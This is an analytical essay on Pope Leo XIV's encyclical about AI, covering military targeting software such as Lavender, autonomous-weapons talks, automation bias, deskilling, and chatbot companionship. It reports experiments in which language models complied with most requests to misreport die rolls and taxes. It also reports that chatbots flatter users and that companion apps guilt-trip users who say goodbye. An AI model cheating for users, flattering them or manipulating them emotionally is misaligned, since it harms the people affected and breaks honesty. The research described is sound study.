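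The requirement of human control is the most useful one for judging particular systems. Leo writes that people cannot delegate lethal force to "opaque or automated processes". "Automated" covers a weapon that fires by itself, while "opaque" can also cover software that only gives advice, if the person following the advice cannot find out what it is based on.

### Weapons that attack and software that recommends

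A soldier might launch an autonomous drone that circles over a valley and dives at whatever its software classifies as a tank. She has decided to attack tanks in that valley, but she may not know which one the drone will hit, or when. Activists say armies have already used drones that strike independently in a few conflicts, though not widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

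Targeting software recommends a person or building to strike, an officer approves the recommendation, and a pilot or gunner carries out the attack. Formally, a human being has authorised every death, just as a teacher authorises a grade when approving a proposed mark with a click.

### Lavender

The best-known example of recommendation software is Lavender, which the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call described it in April 2024, relying on six Israeli intelligence officers whom they did not name. By their account it worked roughly like this:

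1. The army held surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people.
2. The software learned what known militants had in common in that data, and gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be one.
3. Officers chose the rating above which a person counted as a suspected militant.
4. An officer looked at each name and approved it.
5. The army struck, often when the man was at home.

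According to +972's *‘Lavender’*, the software marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak, and the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. The total depended on the cut-off officers chose in the third step, which was a moral choice, like deciding what counts as "high risk" in a court's risk score. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* reports that the army loosened its criteria to include low-ranking members.

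One officer said he would spend "20 seconds" on each target and described his role as a rubber stamp. Fortune (2024) reported that the check mostly meant confirming that the target was a man, but said it could not verify the officers' accounts.

At 20 seconds each, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Thirty officers could have given every name ten minutes in the same five weeks. A large army could therefore have spent much more than 20 seconds on each name, although another intelligence officer had told Middle East Eye that human review of every target was "not feasible at all". Ten minutes may still be too little to judge whether a man is a combatant.

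The intelligence unit checked a random sample before approving Lavender for wide use and concluded that it was right 90 per cent of the time, Ynetnews reports. If that rate held for all 37,000 people it marked, about 3,700 were not militants. The officers said the mistakes included policemen, militants' relatives and people who shared a militant's name or had acquired his old phone. Checking that the target was male would not catch most of these mistakes.

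The army denies much of this. In a statement quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it said Lavender is only a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It said analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the definitions in international law.

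The two accounts contradict each other on whether software predicted who was a militant. They could both be true about the human check, since analysts can be required to examine each target and still not do it. Human Rights Watch examined four digital tools the army used in Gaza, including Lavender, and concluded in *Questions and Answers* (2024) that they rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

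### Does a signature amount to control?

If the officers' account is right, the army would have bombed almost the same people had it replaced the reviewers with one line of code that deleted every woman from the list. The decisions were therefore automated even though people signed off on them, like those of the teacher who approves marks without reading them.

Leo's description of human control leads to the same conclusion. The reviewer had some control because she could say no, but she did not know why the software had marked the man. If his brother asked her who had decided that the man was a militant, she could only reply that the software had rated him highly and that he was male. The Dutch benefits official who received a risk score without reasons was in a similar position, except that she had a whole file to search.

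If the army's account is right, an analyst studied separate evidence before each strike and used the software only as a guide to where to look. That could meet Leo's standard. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that such tools could in theory make decisions more accurate by combining many intelligence reports. It says the reported haste probably came from a mix of automation bias, pressure to approve many targets, and analysts' fatigue. Pressure and fatigue would also have spoiled the review of a list compiled by hand.

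Leo's requirement that decisions be traceable is meant for disputes like this. He writes that the chain of responsibility must be "identifiable and verifiable", but nobody outside the army can verify it here. A log of which files each reviewer opened, how long she spent on them and how many names she rejected would do much to settle the dispute. The public argument relies instead on anonymous officers and an army press statement.

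The officers also said that commanders permitted strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for one low-ranking militant. The army says it follows the rules of proportionality, which forbid attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. If the officers are right, people set that limit, and a reviewer who spent an hour on each name would still have applied it.

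### The case for letting weapons decide

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue first that people can be too slow to respond to an attack. A missile flying low over the sea may appear on a ship's radar only a minute or so before it hits, and since the 1980s navies have used guns that can detect and shoot down such missiles automatically. Swarms of cheap drones leave even less time. If a hundred arrive within a minute, a person who has to approve each shot has 0.6 seconds per drone. Insisting on a human decision could mean losing the ship and everyone on board.

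This argument is strong, but it mostly concerns shooting at machines. The Holy See, the Pope's government in its dealings with other states, has proposed rules that leave some room for such defences. It wants a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons, with a clear ban on those that target people or "whose use can be expected to cause accidental human casualties", according to Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. States would regulate the others. The rules could allow a gun that shoots down unmanned drones over open water, but might not allow one over a city, where wreckage falls on streets. Defensive systems can also mistake their targets. In the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen.

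The other main argument, made by the roboticist Ronald Arkin in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), is that machines might kill fewer people by mistake. A robot does not fear dying, so it can wait until it is sure, and it does not want revenge for a dead friend. Human soldiers set a poor standard, since in a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect, and about a tenth reported having mistreated them. The argument has some appeal for Catholics who work on defence. In *A Catholic Security Scholar’s Case for Responsible Military AI*, Albert (2026) describes his two identities as on opposite sides of "a moral and spiritual battlefield".

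A frightened nineteen-year-old at a checkpoint may have two seconds to decide whether an approaching car contains a bomb or a family. A person operating a gun by remote control from a safe place could let the car come closer, as a machine could, because she would not be afraid for her life. Removing the fear requires taking the soldier out of danger, but a human can still make the decision. The argument for full autonomy is stronger where the enemy jams the radio link, because an operator who has lost contact with a weapon cannot decide whether it fires.

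### Who answers for the death

The usual reply to both arguments is that nobody would be responsible for what autonomous weapons do. Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026) quotes a Vatican representative, Pacho, who said that when autonomous weapons become the combatants, human moral judgment disappears, "as does the burden of responsibility". The philosopher Robert Sparrow had already explained the problem in *Killer Robots* (2007). If an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, its programmers can say they never chose the target and had warned that the weapon might make mistakes. The commander can say she didn't choose the target either and couldn't have predicted the choice, and nobody can meaningfully punish the weapon.

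Responsibility need not vanish so completely, because a commander who releases a weapon she cannot predict is answerable for releasing it, as she would be for laying mines beside a school. A narrower responsibility is lost, since nobody answers for having looked at a particular man and decided to kill him. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), an essay on the law and policy blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, objects that the human who authorised the system "is never made to look the killing in the eye". The same is true of most bomber crews, though a crew that bombs a particular house can at least explain why it chose that house.

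Leo holds designers and trainers accountable alongside those who authorise and use the system. This partly closes the responsibility gap Sparrow describes, but it also creates a risk that when many people each do a small part, all of them escape blame. Leo's demand for accountability would be hard to enforce unless decisions could be traced.

If a weapon killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do, Leo's criterion of protecting civilians would favour it, but his criterion of personal responsibility would count against it. He does not rank the criteria, but his ban in paragraph 198 has no exception for accurate machines. If the ban is taken literally, he accepts that some people may die whom a machine would have spared.

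His better answer is in paragraph 197, where he worries that making weapons easier to use will lead to more war. Suppose an army makes 100 strikes and hits the wrong people in 10 of them. A new system halves the error rate to 5 per cent, but it is so cheap and quick to use that the army makes 400 strikes and hits the wrong people in 20. The reports about Lavender fit this pattern, since a tool its users considered accurate let them mark far more people. Whether autonomy generally increases the number of attacks is an empirical question that one army's disputed conduct cannot settle. The Holy See adds that the algorithms of opposing sides could interact in unforeseen ways and escalate a conflict before anyone can stop it.

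### What states agreed in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 members. They decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, urged them to start negotiating binding rules at their November conference. The two warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", as Silverman (2026) reports in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*.

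About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Advocacy groups blamed Russia for most of the obstruction over the years. On 21 November, delegates agreed to develop rules within two years but did not decide whether the rules will be binding.

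A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws called the result "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). Measured against Leo's requirements, the result is only a start on a shared framework. It does not yet oblige any army to keep records or put a human in control, and it omits the moratorium the Holy See wanted during the negotiations. The Holy See had also revived its 2021 proposal for an international organisation to supervise AI, according to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026).

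Even a strong treaty might leave out much of what Leo objects to. The talks concern weapons that identify and attack targets with little or no human oversight. An army using software like Lavender could argue that the treaty does not apply because a human approves every strike.

The countries in favour could also write a treaty among themselves, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. Neither the United States nor Russia joined those treaties. In paragraph 194, Leo sees the same weakness in the treaty banning nuclear weapons. He calls the treaty important but says it risks remaining largely symbolic because the major nuclear powers have not accepted it.

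### What Trump and Xi agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, while the delegates were still negotiating in Geneva. The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

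An officer who spends 20 seconds on a name counts as involved. If a strike on one house is not a "major" operation, the agreement does not require even that. Leo asks for effective and responsible control over every use of lethal force.

The agreement does not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), but that refers to AI in general. Neither side has explained how the agreement will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). When Xi met Joe Biden in 2024, the White House put a much narrower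 commitment in writing, that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The Shenzhen agreement supports a weak form of Leo's principle of human control and does nothing to make decisions traceable. Its shared framework covers two countries, one of which was resisting binding rules in Geneva at the time.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the United States, the sharpest dispute over human control has been about the Department of War's contract with Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic loosened its terms for national security customers but still banned "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, and it refused on 26 February. In March he declared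 Claude a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these details from the judgment that followed.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk. It accepted the government's argument that the risk came from Anthropic's ability to influence its models, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The ruling applied procurement law and does not settle whether a machine may decide to kill. In August a court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

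Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires. The ruling still stood in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the government in three major cases since 2018.

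Leo's encyclical gives some support to each side. If those who design and train a system must answer for what it does, they need to be able to refuse some uses. In paragraph 209 he warns researchers who look only at their own field that they may be unknowingly cooperating with violence. But in paragraph 5 he worries that private companies have gained more power over technology than many governments have. A defence department can reasonably object to a supplier deciding which military operations its software may support, since voters can remove a government but not a company's directors.

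Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare partly meets Leo's requirement of human control. Its wording does not clearly cover software that recommends whom to kill and leaves an officer to approve the list. It also binds only Anthropic's customers, and the Pentagon can buy from another supplier. Permitting "any lawful use" falls further short, because it allows whatever the law does not forbid. Until states agree on binding rules for autonomous weapons, what the law forbids depends mainly on how the Pentagon's lawyers read the general laws of war.

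## What happens when people get used to delegating

A rule that a person must approve every military strike, criminal sentence or loan refusal does little good if that person no longer looks at what she approves. In September Leo XIV warned about people "becoming accustomed" to delegation, a habit that researchers can study. His warning implies that people who rely on a machine stop checking it, lose the skill to decide without it, and feel less responsible for what it does. These effects can occur separately. A doctor might keep her skill but stop checking the machine, or check everything and still not feel responsible for the result.

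### Following a machine that is wrong

In the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term automation bias for trusting a machine over contrary evidence. It includes errors of commission, in which people follow the machine's bad advice, as when a teacher gives a pupil zero because software wrongly reported cheating. It also includes errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine did not flag it, as when a teacher passes a copied essay that the software missed. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology, the most precise way to measure errors of commission is to count how often people abandon a correct answer after seeing a wrong one from the machine.

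*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) used a similar method to compare 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 people from nine countries who were 25 or under and had been to university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

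In the easier rounds, a careful look was enough to find the answer. When the AI's advice was wrong in those rounds, members of the public followed it about 18 per cent of the time and cadets about 8 per cent. These figures are adjusted for differences such as skill at the task and knowledge of AI.

Kahn and colleagues also found a great deal of distrust. Participants in both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of the rounds counted, whereas members of the public followed wrong advice in 9 per cent and cadets in 4 per cent. But the 45 per cent is probably too high. The researchers say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant. That should be about half of the easy rounds with AI advice, but their totals are close to the number of all such rounds. If they also counted rounds in which the AI agreed with a correct answer, some participants who kept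 that answer were recorded as rejecting the AI's advice.

Distrust can still be deadly. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting its combat system's correct identification.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, but hearing this made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain why the cadets' trust was better placed. That is plausible, but the study did not assign people to military training at random, and the cadets took the test in 2025, three years after the public did.

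The researchers also distinguish a person's own bias from the orders she follows. If analysts are following army procedures when they trust software more than it deserves, the commanders are at fault. In a footnote on Lavender, the Israeli targeting software, the researchers say that the first reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had accepted.

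The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions from an AI while labelling data. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work, and people who liked AI also corrected fewer. Many offices make disagreeing with an AI extra work by letting an employee approve a recommendation with one click but requiring a written explanation if she disagrees.

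Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with no stake in the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, on tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker when experts did their own kind of work, and all four studies that found no bias were of this kind. This fits with the American judges who often overrule risk scores.

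The finding closest to Leo's worry about habit comes from a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote. People made more errors of this kind when a machine was consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. People have little reason to keep checking if they rarely find a mistake.

But this does not mean that results get worse overall. Suppose a teacher reviews 1,000 verdicts from software that is wrong 100 times, and she catches 80 of the mistakes. The school then buys better software that is wrong only 10 times, and she relaxes and catches 2. The number of pupils who receive a wrong verdict falls from 20 to 8. The school is right to be pleased with the accuracy, but the teacher now judges very few cases herself, which is what Leo objects to.

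### The colonoscopy studies

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one. Software can now mark possible growths on the video as she works.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres then used it on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its arrival and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, on days without it, they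 found adenomas in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. With the software on, the rate was 25.3 per cent, still below the original.

The study cannot show that the AI caused the fall. Nobody assigned some doctors to use AI and others to work without it, so other changes that winter could be responsible. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the four centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long each doctor spent looking.

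The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, which could happen if their rates that autumn were unusually high by chance. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous growths, per examination as before, but these were rare enough that a small change would have been hard to see.

Three of the Polish researchers later replied to letters about the study, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to give definitive conclusions. The letter offers a less alarming interpretation, called skill reallocation. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and pay more attention to the rest. On this view, the change becomes dangerous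 only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong.

A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had the software, while they used it and after the researchers had taken it away. (Yuichi Mori worked on the Polish study too.) They measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres:

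| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only statistically significant change was the rise among less experienced doctors while they had the software. Both studies could still be right. The Polish doctors were using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with the software than without it, and may never have relied on it. The less experienced group had about 17 months' more practice by the last phase than in the first, which could have hidden a loss.

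In Japan, Okumura and colleagues followed doctors performing colonoscopies for three years and saw no decline in what the doctors detected without AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a comment on that study, calls the result "a reassuring signal". But *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the group examined without AI. It suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. If so, their attention suffers while the software is on, but their skill could be intact.

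*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of lost clinical skill in only one study, the Polish one.

Beginners may be more at risk than the veterans in that study. In *When AI Meets Expertise*, Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian doctors who had used the software. Early-career doctors often responded to every alert, while most late-career doctors distrusted the software and had stopped using it. If this pattern holds generally, the people who rely most on such software are those who have not yet learned to work without it. They may never acquire the skill, and a study comparing them before and after would not detect this. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) mentions similar research on office work with language models, in which fluent help made people think they understood a lot while they learned the least.

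Spotting a growth on a screen is also very different from judging what is right. None of these studies tested whether people get worse at moral decisions after leaving them to software, so they support the Pope's worry about conscience only by analogy.

### Cheating through a machine

It is hard to measure how responsible people feel, but researchers can test whether they behave worse when a machine acts for them. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments, most of which used a standard test of honesty. A participant sees a die roll, reports the number and receives one US cent for each point reported. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who claimed ten sixes earned 60.

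In the first experiment, 597 Americans either reported die rolls themselves or had a computer program do it. Some wrote rules specifying what the program should report for each number. Others chose whether it would learn from examples of honest reports, occasional cheating or nothing but sixes. The rest set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

| How the rolls were reported | Honest participants |
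|---|---|
| By the participant | 95% |
| By a program following the participant's rules | about 75% |
| By a program trained on examples the participant chose | about 50% |
| By a program whose goal the participant set on a dial | about 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half of those who had the option did so, and their honesty rates were almost the same.

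Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's wish not to see themselves as dishonest. Someone can turn a dial towards profit without saying how the program should make the money, whereas writing "if the die shows one, report six" is plainly ordering a lie.

The figure for the dial somewhat exaggerates the difference, because participants counted as honest only if they turned the dial all the way to accuracy. But the main results held when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls instead.

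Vague instructions seem to matter more here than AI does. The programs were very simple, and a sales manager can avoid feeling guilty in the same way if she sets her staff a target and never asks how they meet it. When 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, the researchers found no evidence that they asked for more cheating from an AI model than from a person. In a second task, participants earned money and then had to declare it for a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 83 per cent of the income and a person to declare 85 per cent.

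The larger difference was in how often AI and human agents complied with requests to cheat. When asked to cheat as much as possible on the die rolls, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 98 per cent of the time, and Llama 3.3 did so 79 per cent of the time. On the tax task, the models complied with about 60 per cent of such requests. Human agents complied with only about 25 to 40 per cent across the two tasks, although they earned more by complying.

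This supports Leo's view that something is missing when no person carries out the order. Many of the human agents gave up money rather than lie for someone else. A clerk who refuses to falsify a return can stop a dishonest manager, but these models would mostly have complied.

All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so their rates of obedience may be a poor guide to current systems. GPT-4, the oldest of the four, responded best to warnings against cheating. Köbis and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained the later models more strongly to please users.

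The experiments provide weaker evidence about the feeling of responsibility, because participants' answers about their moral emotions showed no clear pattern. The researchers also found little sign that participants grew to like delegating. After trying the task both ways, 74 per cent said they would rather do it themselves in future, though reporting die rolls is so easy that delegating it saves almost no effort.

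### Remedies that researchers have tested

One remedy is to make people decide before they see the machine's answer. According to *Trusting the Tool*, earlier experiments found that this reduces over-reliance. It does not eliminate the problem, since everyone in the West Point experiment decided first and some still deferred to wrong advice. From Leo's point of view, the practice has the further advantage of ensuring that a person has judged the case. A judge, for example, could write down her own view of a defendant before opening the risk score. But this takes time, and employers often buy these systems to save time.

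Explanations are less reliable. They can increase over-reliance, perhaps because a machine seems more trustworthy when its answers come with reasons, but they reduce it when checking an answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A note pointing to the childcare hours would have helped the Dutch benefits official check the machine's answer, but a list of twenty weighted factors might only have impressed her.

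Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work with the AI switched off to preserve skill. They did not test this, and the Polish figures give some reason to doubt it. After the software arrived, the doctors there still worked without it in nearly half of their examinations, and detection fell in those examinations. If the AI did cause the fall, switching it off from time to time was not enough to prevent it.

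Köbis and colleagues tested ways of making AI models refuse to cheat. They tried a general reminder about fairness, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and an outright ban on misreporting, each placed either in the model's background instructions or at the end of the user's request. The ban at the end of the request worked best. With any of the other five versions, the three newer models still usually cheated on the die rolls when asked. Such a ban is hard to apply widely because somebody has to write one for every task.

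Changing how people give instructions may be more practical. Five times as many participants were honest when they had to write explicit rules as when they set a dial. A company could remove the dial from its own software without waiting for a better model.

### How well the three claims hold up

The evidence is strongest that people check machines too little, particularly when the machine is usually right and correcting it takes effort. But the effect is smaller among experts doing their own work, and some people ignore good advice. Experiments provide good support for a narrower version of the claim about responsibility, that people cheat more when they can leave a machine to work out how. It is unclear whether they also feel less responsible. The claim that people lose skills has the weakest support, because it depends largely on one study of 19 doctors, and two later studies found no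 such loss.

Leo warned about becoming accustomed to delegation, which takes time, but most of the experiments on checking and cheating lasted a single session. The colonoscopy studies followed people for months or years, but their results conflict.

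## Chatbots as friends and advisers

In his September warning, Pope Leo XIV also complained that relationships are becoming less personal and more virtual. He had explained this worry in paragraph 100 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, on people's private use of AI. He grants that a machine's imitation of advice, empathy, friendship "and even love" can be "at times genuinely helpful". But he writes that simulated words build only the appearance of a relationship, and that less discerning users may think a real person is behind them.

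He considers this mistake less dangerous than the prospect that people "may gradually lose the very desire to form genuine human connections", which could happen even to someone who knows she is talking to software. He thinks the imitation is especially risky where real relationships are lacking. The EU requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, which should prevent the mistake but won't stop anyone from losing interest in other people.

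Leo had given some of his reasons in January, in *Preserving Human Voices and Faces* (2026), his message for the Church's World Day of Social Communications. He wrote that chatbots are excessively "affectionate" and always present, so they can become "hidden architects of our emotional states". People who replace friends with chatbots create "a world of mirrors" around themselves and miss the chance to meet others, who are always different from them. He asked for regulation to protect people from forming emotional attachments to chatbots.

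Leo sees part of a friend's value in the fact that she is not like us and does not always suit us. She disagrees, gets bored and sometimes needs a lift to the hospital. In paragraph 114 of the encyclical, he says that people learn to care for one another through lived experience, such as reading to a child or keeping an elderly person company. A chatbot does not offer this experience, because it can listen to people for hours without needing them to listen in return.

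### What makes a chatbot feel like a companion

Some companies build apps for companionship, such as Character.AI, where users talk to fictional characters, romantic partners or mentors. But most people who look for company from AI use a general assistant such as ChatGPT, according to *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's survey of 2,028 British adults, a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4 per cent did so daily.

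In a four-week experiment, Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a chatbot with access to their past chats and others a chatbot without it. The two groups found the chatbots equally engaging and likeable, even though a chatbot that stores earlier conversations can ask how a job interview went. Memory may matter more over years than over four weeks.

Part of the appeal of chatbots is that people can talk to them at three in the morning without owing anyone a favour or feeling guilty about waking them.

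Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested its effect by asking 391 people to discuss a personal problem with either a model that affirmed their views or a neutral one. People rated the affirming model higher for emotional support and for making them feel valued, but no higher for useful information. People in a separate group had said they wanted the first two kinds of support mainly from family and friends.

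Finally, companies have reasons to keep people talking. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his co-authors found in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* that popular companion apps often responded to a user's goodbye by trying to make her feel guilty or hinting at something she would miss. Training can unintentionally push general assistants in the same direction, because developers use people's ratings of short conversations, and warmth makes a good first impression. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on a ten-point scale for how much they behaved as if seeking a relationship. The average rose by almost one point a year.

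### Young people, AI and loneliness

In the largest recent survey, the polling company Gallup questioned more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that a third had used AI as a companion and 68 per cent had asked it for advice. In most countries, users were more likely to rate the quality of the companionship as middling than as high or low, though almost half of those in Australia rated it highly, compared with 12 per cent in Poland.

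About 93 per cent of the young people had at least one strong in-person friendship, so at least 26 per cent of the whole sample, or about four-fifths of the companion users, must have had both such a friendship and an AI companion. The typical user therefore has a strong in-person friendship, unlike the isolated person Leo worries about most. However, young people with online-only friends were more likely than others to use AI for company.

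The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that 27 per cent of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with chatbots. *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that nearly half of those surveyed aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot, although 68 per cent said it was easy to talk to friends about such things. The surveys asked different questions, so their percentages do not show whether American adults or young Europeans do this more.

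Gallup found that young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier. That could happen even if AI had no effect on loneliness. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 young people are already lonely, and that half of them start using an AI companion, as do a quarter of the others. There are then 150 lonely users and 175 other users, so 46 per cent of users are lonely, compared with 22 per cent of non-users. A third factor, such as moving to a new city, could also cause both the loneliness and the chatting. Gallup's researchers say their findings cannot distinguish between these explanations.

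Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year, which helps to show whether chatbot use or loneliness came first. It also recorded major life events. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reported the study under a headline stating that talking to a chatbot will make people lonelier. That claim is too strong, because nobody assigned people to use chatbots, and a person's life can get worse in ways that a survey doesn't record.

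### What the experiments found

Randomised trials assign chatbot use by chance, so each group should have a similar mix of lonely and sociable people. The trials of chatbot companionship still seem to contradict one another, largely because researchers compared chatbots with different things and measured loneliness at different times.

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., Journal of Consumer Research, 2026) reports the most encouraging results. People felt less lonely after a session with a companion chatbot than after watching YouTube videos. The benefit was about as large as that of talking to a stranger, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of this research. In another experiment, daily conversations with a chatbot kept relieving participants' loneliness over a week. Feeling heard accounted for much of the effect.

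These benefits are real, but a chatbot can easily match a stranger in a single conversation. Strangers who keep writing to each other can become friends. The review also covers a trial that followed people over time, in which texting a randomly chosen peer reduced loneliness more than a highly supportive chatbot did.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared the companion app Replika with word games. For 21 days, 183 people used one or the other. The chatbot had no overall effect on their loneliness or relationships. When the researchers followed up four weeks later, they found that the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot.

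*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known trial, run by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

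By the end, participants were on average very slightly less lonely and socialised very slightly less. Since everyone had a chatbot, the time of year could explain both changes. After adjustment for time spent, people using either voice were very slightly less lonely than people using text, and people given personal topics were very slightly lonelier than people who chose their own.

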